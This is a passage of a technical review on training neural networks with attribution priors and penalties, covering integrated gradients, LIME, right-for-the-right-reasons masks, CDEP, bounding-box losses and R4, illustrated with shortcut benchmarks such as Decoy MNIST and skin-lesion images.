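# Training Models for Better Feature Attributions: Attribution Priors and Regularisers for Fidelity and Stability

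## Feature attributions and what it means to train for them

A feature attribution is a set of scores for how much each feature of an input contributed to one prediction by a machine learning model. The features are pixels or patches of pixels in a photograph, words in a text, and entries in a patient record. Developers, auditors and doctors use attributions to check which features a prediction depends on, because nobody can work this out by reading the millions of parameters of a neural network.

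Most attribution methods are post hoc, meaning that a developer trains the model for accuracy alone and computes attributions afterwards. If the attributions are noisy or show that the model depends on the wrong thing, the method cannot fix the problem. Research that took shape in the late 2010s therefore uses attributions during training by adding a term that depends on them to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) call such a term an attribution prior in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*.

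### One prediction and three attributions

Suppose a program scores photographs of huskies and wolves from two measurements, each between 0 and 1: the share of snow in the background, s, and the length of the animal's muzzle, m. Its wolf score is

f(s, m) = min(1, 2s + 0.5m).

The score is 2s + 0.5m, capped at 1, where s measures snow and m measures muzzle. Below the cap, snow counts four times as much as muzzle. For a photograph with s = 0.8 and m = 0.4, the sum is 1.8, so the score is 1. How much of that score comes from the snow?

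The simplest feature attribution is the input gradient, the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes it as a first-order account of the model's behaviour near the input, where changing a feature with a large gradient would alter the output. For this photograph, both derivatives are zero because a little more or less snow leaves the score at its maximum. This correctly describes the effect of small changes but doesn't explain why the score is 1 rather than 0, a problem called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a one-feature function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat part, the gradient gives the only feature no credit.

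Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a reference input b, often called the baseline (a black image, for instance), moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα.

With no snow and zero muzzle length as the reference, the wolf score rises over the first five ninths of the path and stays flat for the rest. The attribution is 0.8 × 2 × 5/9, or about 0.89, for snow and 0.4 × 0.5 × 5/9, or about 0.11, for muzzle length. They add up to 1, which is the difference between the photograph's score and the reference's. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

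Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, while a method from the economics of cost sharing assigns half to each feature. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

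LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no derivatives. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) switch off parts of the input at random and record the model's output for each altered copy. They then fit a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and use its coefficients as the attribution. The wolf example allows only four copies. The score is 1 with both measurements present, 1 with snow alone, 0.2 with muzzle alone and 0 with neither. A least-squares fit with equal weights and a constant term gives snow a coefficient of 0.90 and muzzle 0.10, close to the integrated gradients.

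### Four standards that can disagree

Fidelity is how closely a simple local explanation, usually a linear one, predicts the model's outputs near an input. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) measures it as the expected squared error E[(g(z) − f(z))²], where g is the explanation, f is the model, and z is a random point from a neighbourhood of the input. A lower error means higher fidelity. The linear fit above is off by 0.05 on each of its four copies, so its squared error is 0.0025.

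Stability is how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. Plumb and colleagues measure it by the expected squared distance between the attribution at x and the attributions at nearby points. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use the largest change within a given radius, which they call max-sensitivity.

The other two standards are faithfulness and plausibility. An attribution is faithful if the features it ranks highly are those the output depends on, and plausible if it agrees with what people think the model should use. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that research on language models often conflated the two. They object to having people rate explanations for faithfulness because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would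 not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility instead.

Stability is the easiest of the four to satisfy with an uninformative attribution. A method that returned 0.5 for snow and 0.5 for muzzle on every photograph would be perfectly stable but carry no information about any of them. Yeh and colleagues observe that the explanation with the lowest possible sensitivity is always a constant like this, so a stability score means little without some measure of accuracy.

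Fidelity and faithfulness, which some papers treat as the same thing, differ when the model's score is saturated. With the wolf score saturated at 1, the input gradient is zero and correctly predicts that small changes to the photograph won't affect the score, so it has perfect fidelity in a small enough neighbourhood. But removing the snow altogether lowers the score to 0.2, which the gradient fails to predict. The infidelity measure of Yeh and colleagues captures this failure by comparing the change in output that an attribution implies with the actual change under large perturbations. Both measurements are correct, but they apply to changes of different sizes.

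A faithful attribution can also look absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Snow was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the intended task. They showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with LIME's. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The explanations were useful because they were implausible. A convincing but unfaithful explanation is dangerous, and Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees one for a predicted risk of reoffending.

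Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly, so they rely on proxies, such as erasing the top-ranked features and watching the output. These proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists faithfulness as an open validation problem. A common precaution is to report the standards separately. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), which trains image models to keep their attributions consistent when an image is flipped, has separate columns for accuracy, stability and two erasure-style tests of faithfulness. It reports much better stability with a small loss of accuracy.

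Some instability comes from the model itself. Two photographs with the same muzzle length of 0.4 but snow of 0.39 and 0.41 have nearly equal wolf scores, 0.98 and 1, yet their input gradients are (2, 0.5) and (0, 0). Both gradients are exact, and they differ because the score function has a sharp corner between the two photographs. Any method that reports local slopes will jump there. Averaging gradients over a wider region hides the jump, but Ross warns that such smoothing may conceal a real sensitivity of the model. The alternative is to train a model without the corner.

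### The training objective

Erion and colleagues write the general objective as

θ* = argmin over θ of L(θ; X, y) + λ Ω(Φ(θ, X)).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L for the prediction loss on inputs X and labels y, Φ for the model's attributions on those inputs, and Ω for a function that turns the attributions into a single penalty. The regularisation strength λ sets how heavily this penalty is weighted relative to the prediction loss. At λ = 0, training ignores the attributions. When λ is very large, the prediction loss hardly counts, and Ross found that accuracy then drops to the level of random guessing. Training with a finite λ discourages unwanted attributions but doesn't rule them out.

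Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, apply the same form of loss to language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters instead of small classifiers. They add λ times an attribution penalty to the task loss, but their attributions score concepts inside the network, such as agreement with the user, instead of input features.

The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics. Suppose that, before seeing the labels, we assign a set of attributions Φ a probability proportional to exp(−λΩ(Φ)). The most probable model given the data maximises the product of this prior and the likelihood of the labels. It therefore minimises the negative logarithm of that product, which is, up to a constant, the negative log likelihood plus λΩ(Φ). This is the objective above whenever the prediction loss is a negative log likelihood, as the usual cross-entropy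 loss is. Penalising the square of the snow attribution then amounts to a prior belief that this attribution is normally distributed around zero with variance 1/(2λ). Raising λ from 1 to 100 reduces the standard deviation from about 0.71 to 0.07. An absolute-value penalty corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, so it tolerates a few large attributions more readily.

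This interpretation helps in choosing a penalty, but it should not be taken too literally, because hardly anyone derives λ from a belief about variances. Ross, for instance, recommends raising λ until the two terms of the loss are roughly equal in size.

### Differentiating a derivative

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which needs the derivative of the whole loss with respect to every parameter. If the penalty contains an input gradient, training has to differentiate twice, first with respect to the input and then with respect to the parameters.

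The wolf score is linear below its ceiling, so the input gradient for snow is the weight on snow, w = 2. A squared penalty on this gradient is λw², and its derivative with respect to w is 2λw, so the penalty pulls the weight towards zero at each training step. In a deep network, the input gradient depends on the weights of every layer, and computing it takes a complete backward pass (backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from output to input). Differentiating the penalty means backpropagating through that pass as well. Drucker and Le Cun introduced this procedure in 1992 as double backpropagation.

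Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, describes the method as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth, formed by placing the backward pass after the forward pass. Software can do this without writing out the full matrix of second derivatives. Etmann counts the most computationally demanding layer operations for a network of L layers: 2L − 1 for ordinary training, 4L − 1 with a penalty on the gradient of the loss, and 5L − 2 with a penalty on the gradient of some other quantity, since that case can reuse less of the work. For 50 layers the counts are 99, 199 and 248. This agrees well with the measurements of Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), who report slightly more than double the training time per batch in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. Penalising the gradient of every output of a classifier separately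 takes much more computation, because the extra work grows with the number of classes.

Many networks consist of ReLUs, units that pass positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is piecewise linear in its input, so its second derivatives with respect to the input are zero within each piece. Training can still use the penalty because the second differentiation is with respect to the weights, and Etmann shows that the penalty varies with them. The penalty can jump when a unit switches on or off, but averaging over a batch of examples softens the jumps.

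A more serious limitation is saturation. At the photograph with s = 0.8, the input gradient is zero, so a gradient penalty is also zero and does not train the model to rely less on snow, even though snow produced most of the score. Integrated gradients would show the dependence, but they take 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per input, which is a lot of computation to repeat at every training step. Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues designed for use in training, spread that computation over many steps. LIME is slower still. On a set of newsgroup posts, Ross timed it at 2.59 seconds per explanation, against about half a millisecond for an input gradient. These were rough laptop timings, but the gap is a factor of several thousand.

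### Two aims: content and quality

Researchers add attribution penalties for two different reasons, which Plumb and colleagues separate in a table comparing their method, ExpO, with three others. ExpO penalises a model when a linear explanation fits it badly near a training point. "Right for the right reasons", from Ross and colleagues, penalises input gradients on features a person has marked as irrelevant. Self-explaining neural networks have a special architecture that yields stable explanations. Functional transparency for structured data makes models of graphs and time series locally simpler.

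| Method | What it aims to change | Type of explanation | Needs domain knowledge | Works with any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right for the right reasons | Content | Gradient | Yes | Yes |
| ExpO | Quality | Neighbourhood | No | Yes |
| Self-explaining neural networks | Quality | Gradient | No | No |
| Functional transparency | Quality | Neighbourhood | Sometimes | Yes |

Content means which features the model uses. Training for content requires someone to know which features are wrong, and it succeeds if the model stops depending on them. Quality means how well an explanation describes the model, whichever features the model uses. If the wolf program had no ceiling and were just the sum 2s + 0.5m, a linear explanation would fit it perfectly and the program's gradient would be the same for every photograph. Its explanations would then be of the highest quality, even though it relied on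 snow as heavily as before. A program that didn't use snow, but whose output rose and fell erratically as muzzle length increased, would meet the goal for content but not for quality.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for caring about attribution quality. It defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could still be, beyond what the prediction alone does. Complexity here means roughly how well the functions in the set can fit random noise. If the model might be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point is uninformative, because the function can bend sharply right next to that point. Gradients become informative once the candidate functions have small gradients and small curvature (the rate at which the gradient changes).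 A training penalty can push a model towards that class, but the person reading the explanation must also have grounds to believe that the model belongs there. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such properties alongside the explanation.

In practice the two aims overlap, because every penalty changes the model and may change which features it relies on. If an annotator marks every feature as irrelevant, the right-for-the-right-reasons penalty becomes a uniform penalty on input gradients, which requires no domain knowledge. Ross uses that version to make models simpler to explain and harder to fool. A developer who trains for attribution quality therefore still has to check which features the new model relies on, and one who trains for content cannot assume that the remaining attributions are stable.

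## Penalising attribution on features known to be irrelevant

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) introduced the right-for-the-right-reasons penalty for neural networks in *Right for the Right Reasons*. The penalty relies on a mask, an annotation that marks the irrelevant features of each input, such as the snow in a photograph of a wolf. Most later methods keep this basic scheme but either penalise a different attribution or apply the penalty over a wider region of inputs.

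### The loss, term by term

For one training example x with label y, the loss is

L = −log p(y | x) + λ₁ Σⱼ (mⱼ · ∂/∂xⱼ Σₖ log pₖ(x))² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. In the second term, mⱼ is 1 if an annotator marked feature j as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so only the gradients of irrelevant features enter the sum. If the mask covers only the snow in a wolf photograph, the muzzle pixels add nothing to the penalty. The third term is weight decay, which penalises the size of every parameter θᵢ. Ross and colleagues give it a small weight, λ₂ = 0.0001, but later work found that the masked penalty can depend heavily on weight decay.

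Each example has its own mask, because the pixels that show snow in one photograph may show the animal in another. An unannotated example gets a mask of zeros and still contributes to the prediction loss. The penalty discourages the model from using masked features but does not delete them, so the method can tolerate some errors in the mask.

Penalising gradients on irrelevant features is easier than rewarding gradients on relevant ones, because the right gradient for an irrelevant feature is zero. Even a relevant feature should often have a small gradient, for instance when the input is far from the boundary between two classes, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

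The penalty uses log probabilities, which Ross and colleagues found worked best. A two-class model shows one likely reason. Let z be the log-odds of the first class, p its probability and z′ the derivative of z with respect to a masked feature. The gradient of p is p(1 − p)z′, which is only about 0.01z′ at p = 0.99, so a penalty on it would barely affect confident predictions. The gradient of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p)z′, which is −0.98z′ at the same p, so the log form does penalise a confident prediction that depends on the masked feature. It does not penalise dependence hidden by saturation deeper in the model, where z′ itself is zero.

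λ₁ is hard to choose by validation accuracy, the usual method, because the validation data usually contain the same shortcut, so the model that exploits it scores best. This is why the rule is to balance the first two terms instead. In most of Ross and colleagues' experiments, this meant setting λ₁ to 1000, and an error of a factor of ten made little difference to accuracy.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

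Ross and colleagues made Decoy MNIST, now a standard test for these methods, by adding a 4 × 4 grey square to a random corner of each handwritten digit image in MNIST. In the training images, the shade of the square encodes the digit (255 − 25y for digit y), and in the test images it is random. Their small network reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary MNIST. With the decoys, training accuracy rose to 99.6% and test accuracy fell to 55%. When they masked the squares, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary MNIST.

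The same pattern appeared in tabular data that joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that either set could predict the label. An ordinary network scored 92% on average with the full test data and 81% without the four iris columns. Networks trained with the iris columns masked scored almost the same with and without them.

A third dataset contains 5 × 5 colour images whose labels can be predicted by either of two rules: the four corner pixels share a colour, or the three top-middle pixels all differ. With ordinary training, the network always learned the corner rule. Masking the corners in only about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, made it switch to the other rule, and 50 masks were enough if every training batch included some annotated examples. Masks also reduced the amount of training data needed. With every pixel except the corners masked, the network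 reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks.

In all three cases the researchers had planted the shortcut, so they knew exactly where it was. The results show that the penalty works when the mask is perfect.

When nobody can draw a mask, Ross and colleagues propose building one from a model's gradients. They train an ordinary model and mark as irrelevant every feature whose gradient is at least 0.67 times the largest for that example. They then train a second model with this mask, add the features with that model's largest gradients to the mask, and repeat until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. A domain expert chooses among the resulting models. On Decoy MNIST, one round was enough to recover the baseline accuracy, but by the last round the network had begun to use the decoy squares again. On a set of newsgroup posts, test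 accuracy was unstable from round to round.

Ross later described a simple case in which this search fails. Two features are both positive in one class and both negative in the other, so either alone would separate the classes. The first network learns a diagonal boundary that uses both features, so the mask covers both and every later model gets the same uniform penalty. Ross's remedy is to train all the models simultaneously.

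### Penalising groups of features

A gradient has a separate entry for each pixel, but a shortcut is often a shape or a coloured object. Contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), introduced in *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019), therefore penalises an attribution for a whole group of features. It uses contextual decomposition, which splits the signal at every layer into a part β that comes from the group and a remainder γ. The split is easy for multiplication by a weight matrix W, since W(β + γ) = Wβ + Wγ, but nonlinear layers need special rules. At the output, β + γ equals the network's raw class scores. The penalty is λ times the absolute difference between the output β, rescaled to a probability, and a user-supplied target, which is zero for a shortcut.

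Rieger and colleagues ran their main test on photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). About half of the benign images contain a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones do, so a network can learn that a patch means no cancer. They found the patches automatically by cutting each image into segments and selecting those whose colour was far from a typical Caucasian skin tone. The table gives F1 scores on test images without patches. F1 combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer predictions that are correct.

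| Training | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, after discarding training images with patches | 0.59 |
| Right for the right reasons | 0.46 |
| CDEP | 0.61 |

CDEP did best, but it beat discarding the patched images by only 0.02. The gradient penalty's poor result is weak evidence against it, because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and a very low learning rate, and they could not search widely for better settings.

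The advantage of working with groups is clearer on a version of MNIST in which each digit has its own colour in training and the colours are inverted in the test set. No region of the image is irrelevant here, so an ordinary mask is useless. Rieger and colleagues instead penalised the contribution of single pixels in isolation, which carry colour but no shape. This raised test accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%. Accuracy stayed at 0.2% with the gradient penalty and reached 10%, the level of random guessing, with a penalty on expected gradients (the sampled form of integrated gradients). On Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut is in a fixed place, all three penalties gave accuracies between 97% and 99%.

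CDEP was also tested on film reviews with planted shortcuts. When "he" appeared only in negative training reviews and "she" only in positive ones, accuracy on test reviews containing these words was 64% with ordinary training and 78% with CDEP.

Rieger and colleagues left expected gradients out of the skin-lesion comparison because of its "prohibitively slow training and large memory requirements". Erion and colleagues, who developed expected gradients, reran the task with the published CDEP code and found that expected gradients trained faster and used less memory than CDEP. The two groups had timed different jobs. Rieger and colleagues froze all but the last layers of the network and computed the decomposition up to that point in advance, while Erion and colleagues trained the whole network. When they did so, their graphics card could hold only four images at a time with CDEP, but more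 with either gradient method.

Rieger and colleagues' own timings on Decoy MNIST are consistent with this account. An epoch (one pass through the training data) took 4.7 seconds without a penalty, 11.2 with the gradient penalty, 17.1 with CDEP and 17.8 with expected gradients. CDEP used the most memory. Erion and colleagues accept that CDEP will probably be more efficient when there are only a few groups to penalise, only part of the network needs training, and the decomposition supports the architecture. If a penalty needs a separate attribution for every feature, CDEP needs an extra forward pass for each one, which is infeasible for images.

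### Heatmaps and bounding boxes

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a popular attribution method for image networks. It uses the coarse feature maps of the last convolutional layer. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The heatmap covers regions instead of single pixels, so an annotator can supervise it with a rough outline. However, each cell of the last layer depends on a wide area of the image, so heat inside the outline does not prove that the pixels outside had no effect.

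Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, applied attribution supervision to models that caption images and answer questions about them. Their before-and-after examples show importance moving to more appropriate regions, which is evidence of plausibility.

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, made a systematic comparison on PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two large sets of everyday photographs. They asked how much annotation is really needed, and used bounding boxes, which are much cheaper to draw than exact outlines. A box around a bicycle also contains a good deal of background, and the choice of loss determines how much that matters. They compared four:

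- The L1 loss compares the heatmap with the box pixel by pixel. It pushes the model to spread attribution evenly over the whole box, background included.
- Per-pixel cross-entropy also rewards high attribution everywhere in the box, and puts no pressure on attribution outside it.
- A generalised form of the right-for-the-right-reasons loss penalises squared attribution outside the box and ignores the inside.
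- The Energy loss, which Rao and colleagues propose, maximises the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box.

They report that the Energy loss keeps attribution on the object even though the boxes include background, and that it still works when the boxes are coarse or only 1% of the training images have them. A small number of boxes also improved accuracy on Waterbirds-100, where every landbird in the training set appears against land and every waterbird against water, while the test set mixes the backgrounds.

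Because the Energy loss is a ratio, a model can improve it without relying any less on the background. If a heatmap has 6 units of positive attribution inside the box and 4 outside, the inside share is 0.6. Raising the attribution inside to 36 lifts that share to 0.9, even though the attribution outside is still 4.

Boxes suit medical imaging because radiologists already draw them. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained 224 models on chest X-rays from VinDr-CXR, covering seven diseases, eight losses and four penalty strengths. In their example of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), supervising Grad-CAM lowered peak validation accuracy by about 1%. Across all tasks, median accuracy hardly changed as the penalty grew, but the mean fell slightly and results became more variable.

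As λ rose from 0.25 to 1, a larger share of the heatmaps' total heat fell inside the boxes, but the hottest half of each map overlapped them less. This overlap measure equals one minus the penalty that Faruqui and Dubey say they minimise, so a heavier penalty should have improved it. Their formula also turns the heatmap into zeros and ones, which would give gradient descent no useful gradient, so they presumably used a differentiable version as the loss. All of these measures compare heatmaps with boxes, so they assess plausibility and don't show whether the models also reason differently.

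### When a zero gradient is not enough

All the gradient penalties above apply at the training examples and nowhere else. Take a model whose output depends on an irrelevant feature z through

g(z) = 10 · max(0, z − 0.1).

At a training example with z = 0, the gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero too. But moving z to 1 changes the output by 9.

The gap remains even if the training data cover both ends of the range. The function 3z² − 2z³ rises from 0 at z = 0 to 1 at z = 1, and its derivative, 6z − 6z², is zero at both ends. If the shortcut is either absent (z = 0) or present (z = 1) in every training image, a model could depend on it completely and the penalty would still be zero.

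In practice networks often avoid such functions, because sharp bends need large weights, which weight decay penalises. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) argue that the gradient penalty works only when combined with weight decay. They fitted a small network to two-dimensional points whose vertical coordinate was irrelevant. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the class boundary ran vertically past each training point, as it should, but curved between the points. It became straight only under strong weight decay.

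They support this with a theorem about Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A Gaussian process has a length scale for each feature, roughly the distance an input must move before the output changes appreciably. Heo and colleagues require the gradient for the irrelevant feature to be zero at every training point, and show that moving this feature by δ can still change the output by an amount that grows with δ and with the expected inverse square of the length scale. The change is small only if the length scale is long, meaning the functions are very smooth. Giving each feature its own degree of smoothness would avoid the problem, but weight decay in a neural network smooths the response to both relevant and irrelevant features, which can reduce accuracy.

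### Bounding the change in output

Heo and colleagues' repair is to train on the change in output directly. To the ordinary loss they add the worst loss that can result when the masked features, and no others, move by up to κ:

α · max over |εⱼ| ≤ κ of ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y),

where ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, ℓ is the prediction loss and α is the weight of the new term. Finding the exact maximum is too hard for a neural network, so they try three approximations. The simplest averages the loss over random perturbations. Another searches for a bad perturbation by gradient steps, which may miss the worst one. The third, interval bound propagation, gives a guarantee.

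Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it. For g with z anywhere in [0, 1], z − 0.1 lies in [−0.1, 0.9], the maximum with zero lies in [0, 0.9], and multiplying by 10 gives [0, 9]. This range shows the dependence on z that the gradient at z = 0 did not show. For a classifier, the procedure gives a range for every class score. Heo and colleagues train the network to classify correctly even when the correct class has its lowest possible score and the other classes have their highest.

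The ranges can be much too wide, because interval arithmetic does not record that two quantities came from the same input. If two units both output z and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but for z in [0, 1] interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. This extra width accumulates from layer to layer, and Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for networks of fewer than four layers.

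Training on perturbations is less effective when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues give a linear example in which D irrelevant features each equal the label in the training data and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. With random perturbations, the fitted weight on the relevant feature is K/(K + D). For K = 10, this is 0.5 with 10 irrelevant features and 0.01 with 990. The perturbations largely cancel when the model averages over many irrelevant features, so the average still predicts the label better than the noisy relevant feature does. Heo and colleagues therefore recommend adding the original gradient penalty to the perturbation loss, and report that the combination cut the error rate by 20% to 90% compared with the best earlier method.

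### Bounding the gradient throughout a region

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, go back to the masked gradient but penalise its largest value in a region around the training example. They call this R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". The penalty is

λ · max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖.

The mean value theorem shows why this helps. Suppose that the mask contains only zeros and ones and that the masked gradient has length at most δ everywhere in the region. Let x′ be any point of the region, so that x′ and x differ only in masked features. Every point on the straight line between them also lies in the region, and at some point c on that line

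f(x′) − f(x) = ∇f(c) · (x′ − x).

The unmasked entries of ∇f(c) are multiplied by zero and drop out. The remaining product is at most the length of the masked gradient times the length of the step, which gives

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δε.

A ReLU network has no gradient at its corners, but it is linear between them, so adding up the changes across the linear pieces gives the same bound. For g on [0, 1], the largest gradient is 10, so the bound is 10, while the true change is 9. If each of k masked features can move by ε independently, as in the interval methods, the step can be as long as ε√k, so the bound for the 16 pixels of a decoy square is 4δε.

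Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser bound, δε(1 + ε/2), from a second-order expansion. They assume that a bound on the gradient also bounds the second derivatives, which is not true in general. For example, the slope of 0.001 · sin(1000z) never exceeds 1, but its second derivative reaches 1000. Their final inequality still holds because it is weaker than the one above. However, their theoretical argument against Heo and colleagues' combination, that it leaves the second-order term uncontrolled, fails because a bound on the output over a whole region already includes effects of every order. The choice between the two methods therefore has to be based on experiments.

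Computing the maximum exactly is again too hard, so R4 approximates it in one of three ways. Rand-R4 tries random points in the region and keeps the worst, while Adv-R4 searches for a bad point using gradient steps. Both can underestimate the maximum. Cert-R4 passes intervals through the network and then through the backward pass that computes the gradient. This gives a range for each entry of the gradient, and therefore an upper bound on the maximum. Ghitu and colleagues estimate that the interval operations take at most four times as much computation as a standard forward and backward pass.

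As printed in the paper, all three forms measure how much the gradient changes within the region, while the stated objective measures how large it gets. For a model such as f(z) = 5z, the gradient is 5 everywhere, so a penalty on the change would be zero even though the output depends entirely on z. Adding the original penalty at the training point solves this, because the largest masked gradient is at most the gradient at that point plus the largest change. Ghitu and colleagues do use the size of the gradient itself in their adaptation to text, where a perturbation swaps one word for another.

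The table shows some of their results. The first three columns give worst-group accuracy in percent. The last column gives a score, where higher is better, for how sensitive the model is to relevant features relative to masked ones on Salient ImageNet, a set of photographs with annotated shortcuts.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | ISIC | Plant leaves | Salient ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 | 48.5 |
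| Original gradient penalty | 85.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 | 51.6 |
| Heo and colleagues' combination | 88.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 | not run |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 62.4 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 | 68.5 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 | 71.5 | 82.3 | not run |

The certified form clearly does best on Decoy MNIST. On ISIC, its lead over Heo and colleagues' combination is well within its standard deviation of 9 points, and the random form scores higher than both. However, the random form varied by 29 points between runs on the plant images. R4 usually beats the older methods, but no single form is best on every dataset. The certified form is also limited to small networks, and its accuracy dropped quickly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers from the tuned value. They used the other two forms for ResNet-18, a standard image network, and the language model BERT.

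The ISIC results also illustrate the over-smoothing that Heo and colleagues predicted. The original penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues found that the network had become almost insensitive to both masked and unmasked pixels. On Salient ImageNet, the original penalty reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 95.5%, while the adversarial form of R4 kept it at 99.1%.

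In a test on text, every positive film review in the training set began with the added word "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah". Each test review contained one of the two words, chosen at random. BERT's worst-group accuracy was 0.1% with ordinary training, 64.7% with the original penalty and 83.0% with Adv-R4, although the last two results varied between runs by 20 and 12 points respectively.

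### How many masks, and how accurate?

Masks are hard to obtain, so Ghitu and colleagues also tested the methods with most masks missing. On Decoy MNIST, Cert-R4 kept its worst-group accuracy at every fraction of masks they tried except zero. The random and adversarial forms lost some accuracy, and the accuracy of the older methods dropped quickly.

Part of that contrast may come from weight decay. In this experiment Ghitu and colleagues reduced weight decay in proportion to the number of masks, so the older methods lost masks and weight decay together. They did so because, in an earlier trial with weight decay left at its tuned value, the accuracy of every method that used it hardly changed with the number of masks. This suggests that much of the protection against the decoy squares had come from weight decay, as one would expect from Heo and colleagues' theory. Cert-R4 used no weight decay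 on this dataset, so its result is the clearest evidence that a few masks can be enough.

Ghitu and colleagues then damaged the masks in four ways: shrinking them, enlarging them, shifting them slightly and moving them somewhere else entirely. Shrinking did little harm, while enlarging did the most, because an enlarged mask also covers relevant features, which the penalty then suppresses. They conclude that annotators should put accuracy before quantity.

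This helps to explain why bounding boxes were enough for Rao and colleagues. A box that is too large leaves some background unpenalised, which is the same as shrinking the mask of irrelevant features. A box that cuts off part of the object does more harm.

Another way to save effort is to choose carefully which examples to annotate. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) tries this on networks that classify graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. The penalty is the share of the squared input gradient that falls on irrelevant nodes. Because it is a share, the network can't lower it just by shrinking all its gradients towards zero.

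With masks for every training graph, accuracy on a synthetic two-class task rose from 51–60% to 71–74% across four architectures. The standard deviations over five runs were around 20 points, so the gains are uncertain. On digits converted to graphs, three of the four architectures improved, one from 0.2% to 33.4%, and the fourth got slightly worse.

Younesian and colleagues then annotated only a small part of the training data, choosing graphs by various rules. The rule they favour selects graphs whose attribution is concentrated on few nodes, on the theory that networks rely on simple shortcuts with high confidence. It beat random selection in only four of eight comparisons.

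No selection rule or penalty deals with a shortcut that the annotators have not noticed. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to ignore one shortcut may rely more heavily on another. Rulers are an example in the skin-lesion images, because doctors often place one next to a lesion they believe to be cancerous. In a rough count, Rieger and colleagues found some kind of measure in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. They had masked only the coloured patches, and their networks learned to use the rulers whether or not they were trained with CDEP.

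## Computing attributions cheaply enough to use in training

Where the model is saturated, a penalty on the input gradient is zero, but a penalty on integrated gradients still works. The obstacle is the amount of computation, because training has to differentiate every gradient on the path from the reference to the input.

### The price of integrated gradients

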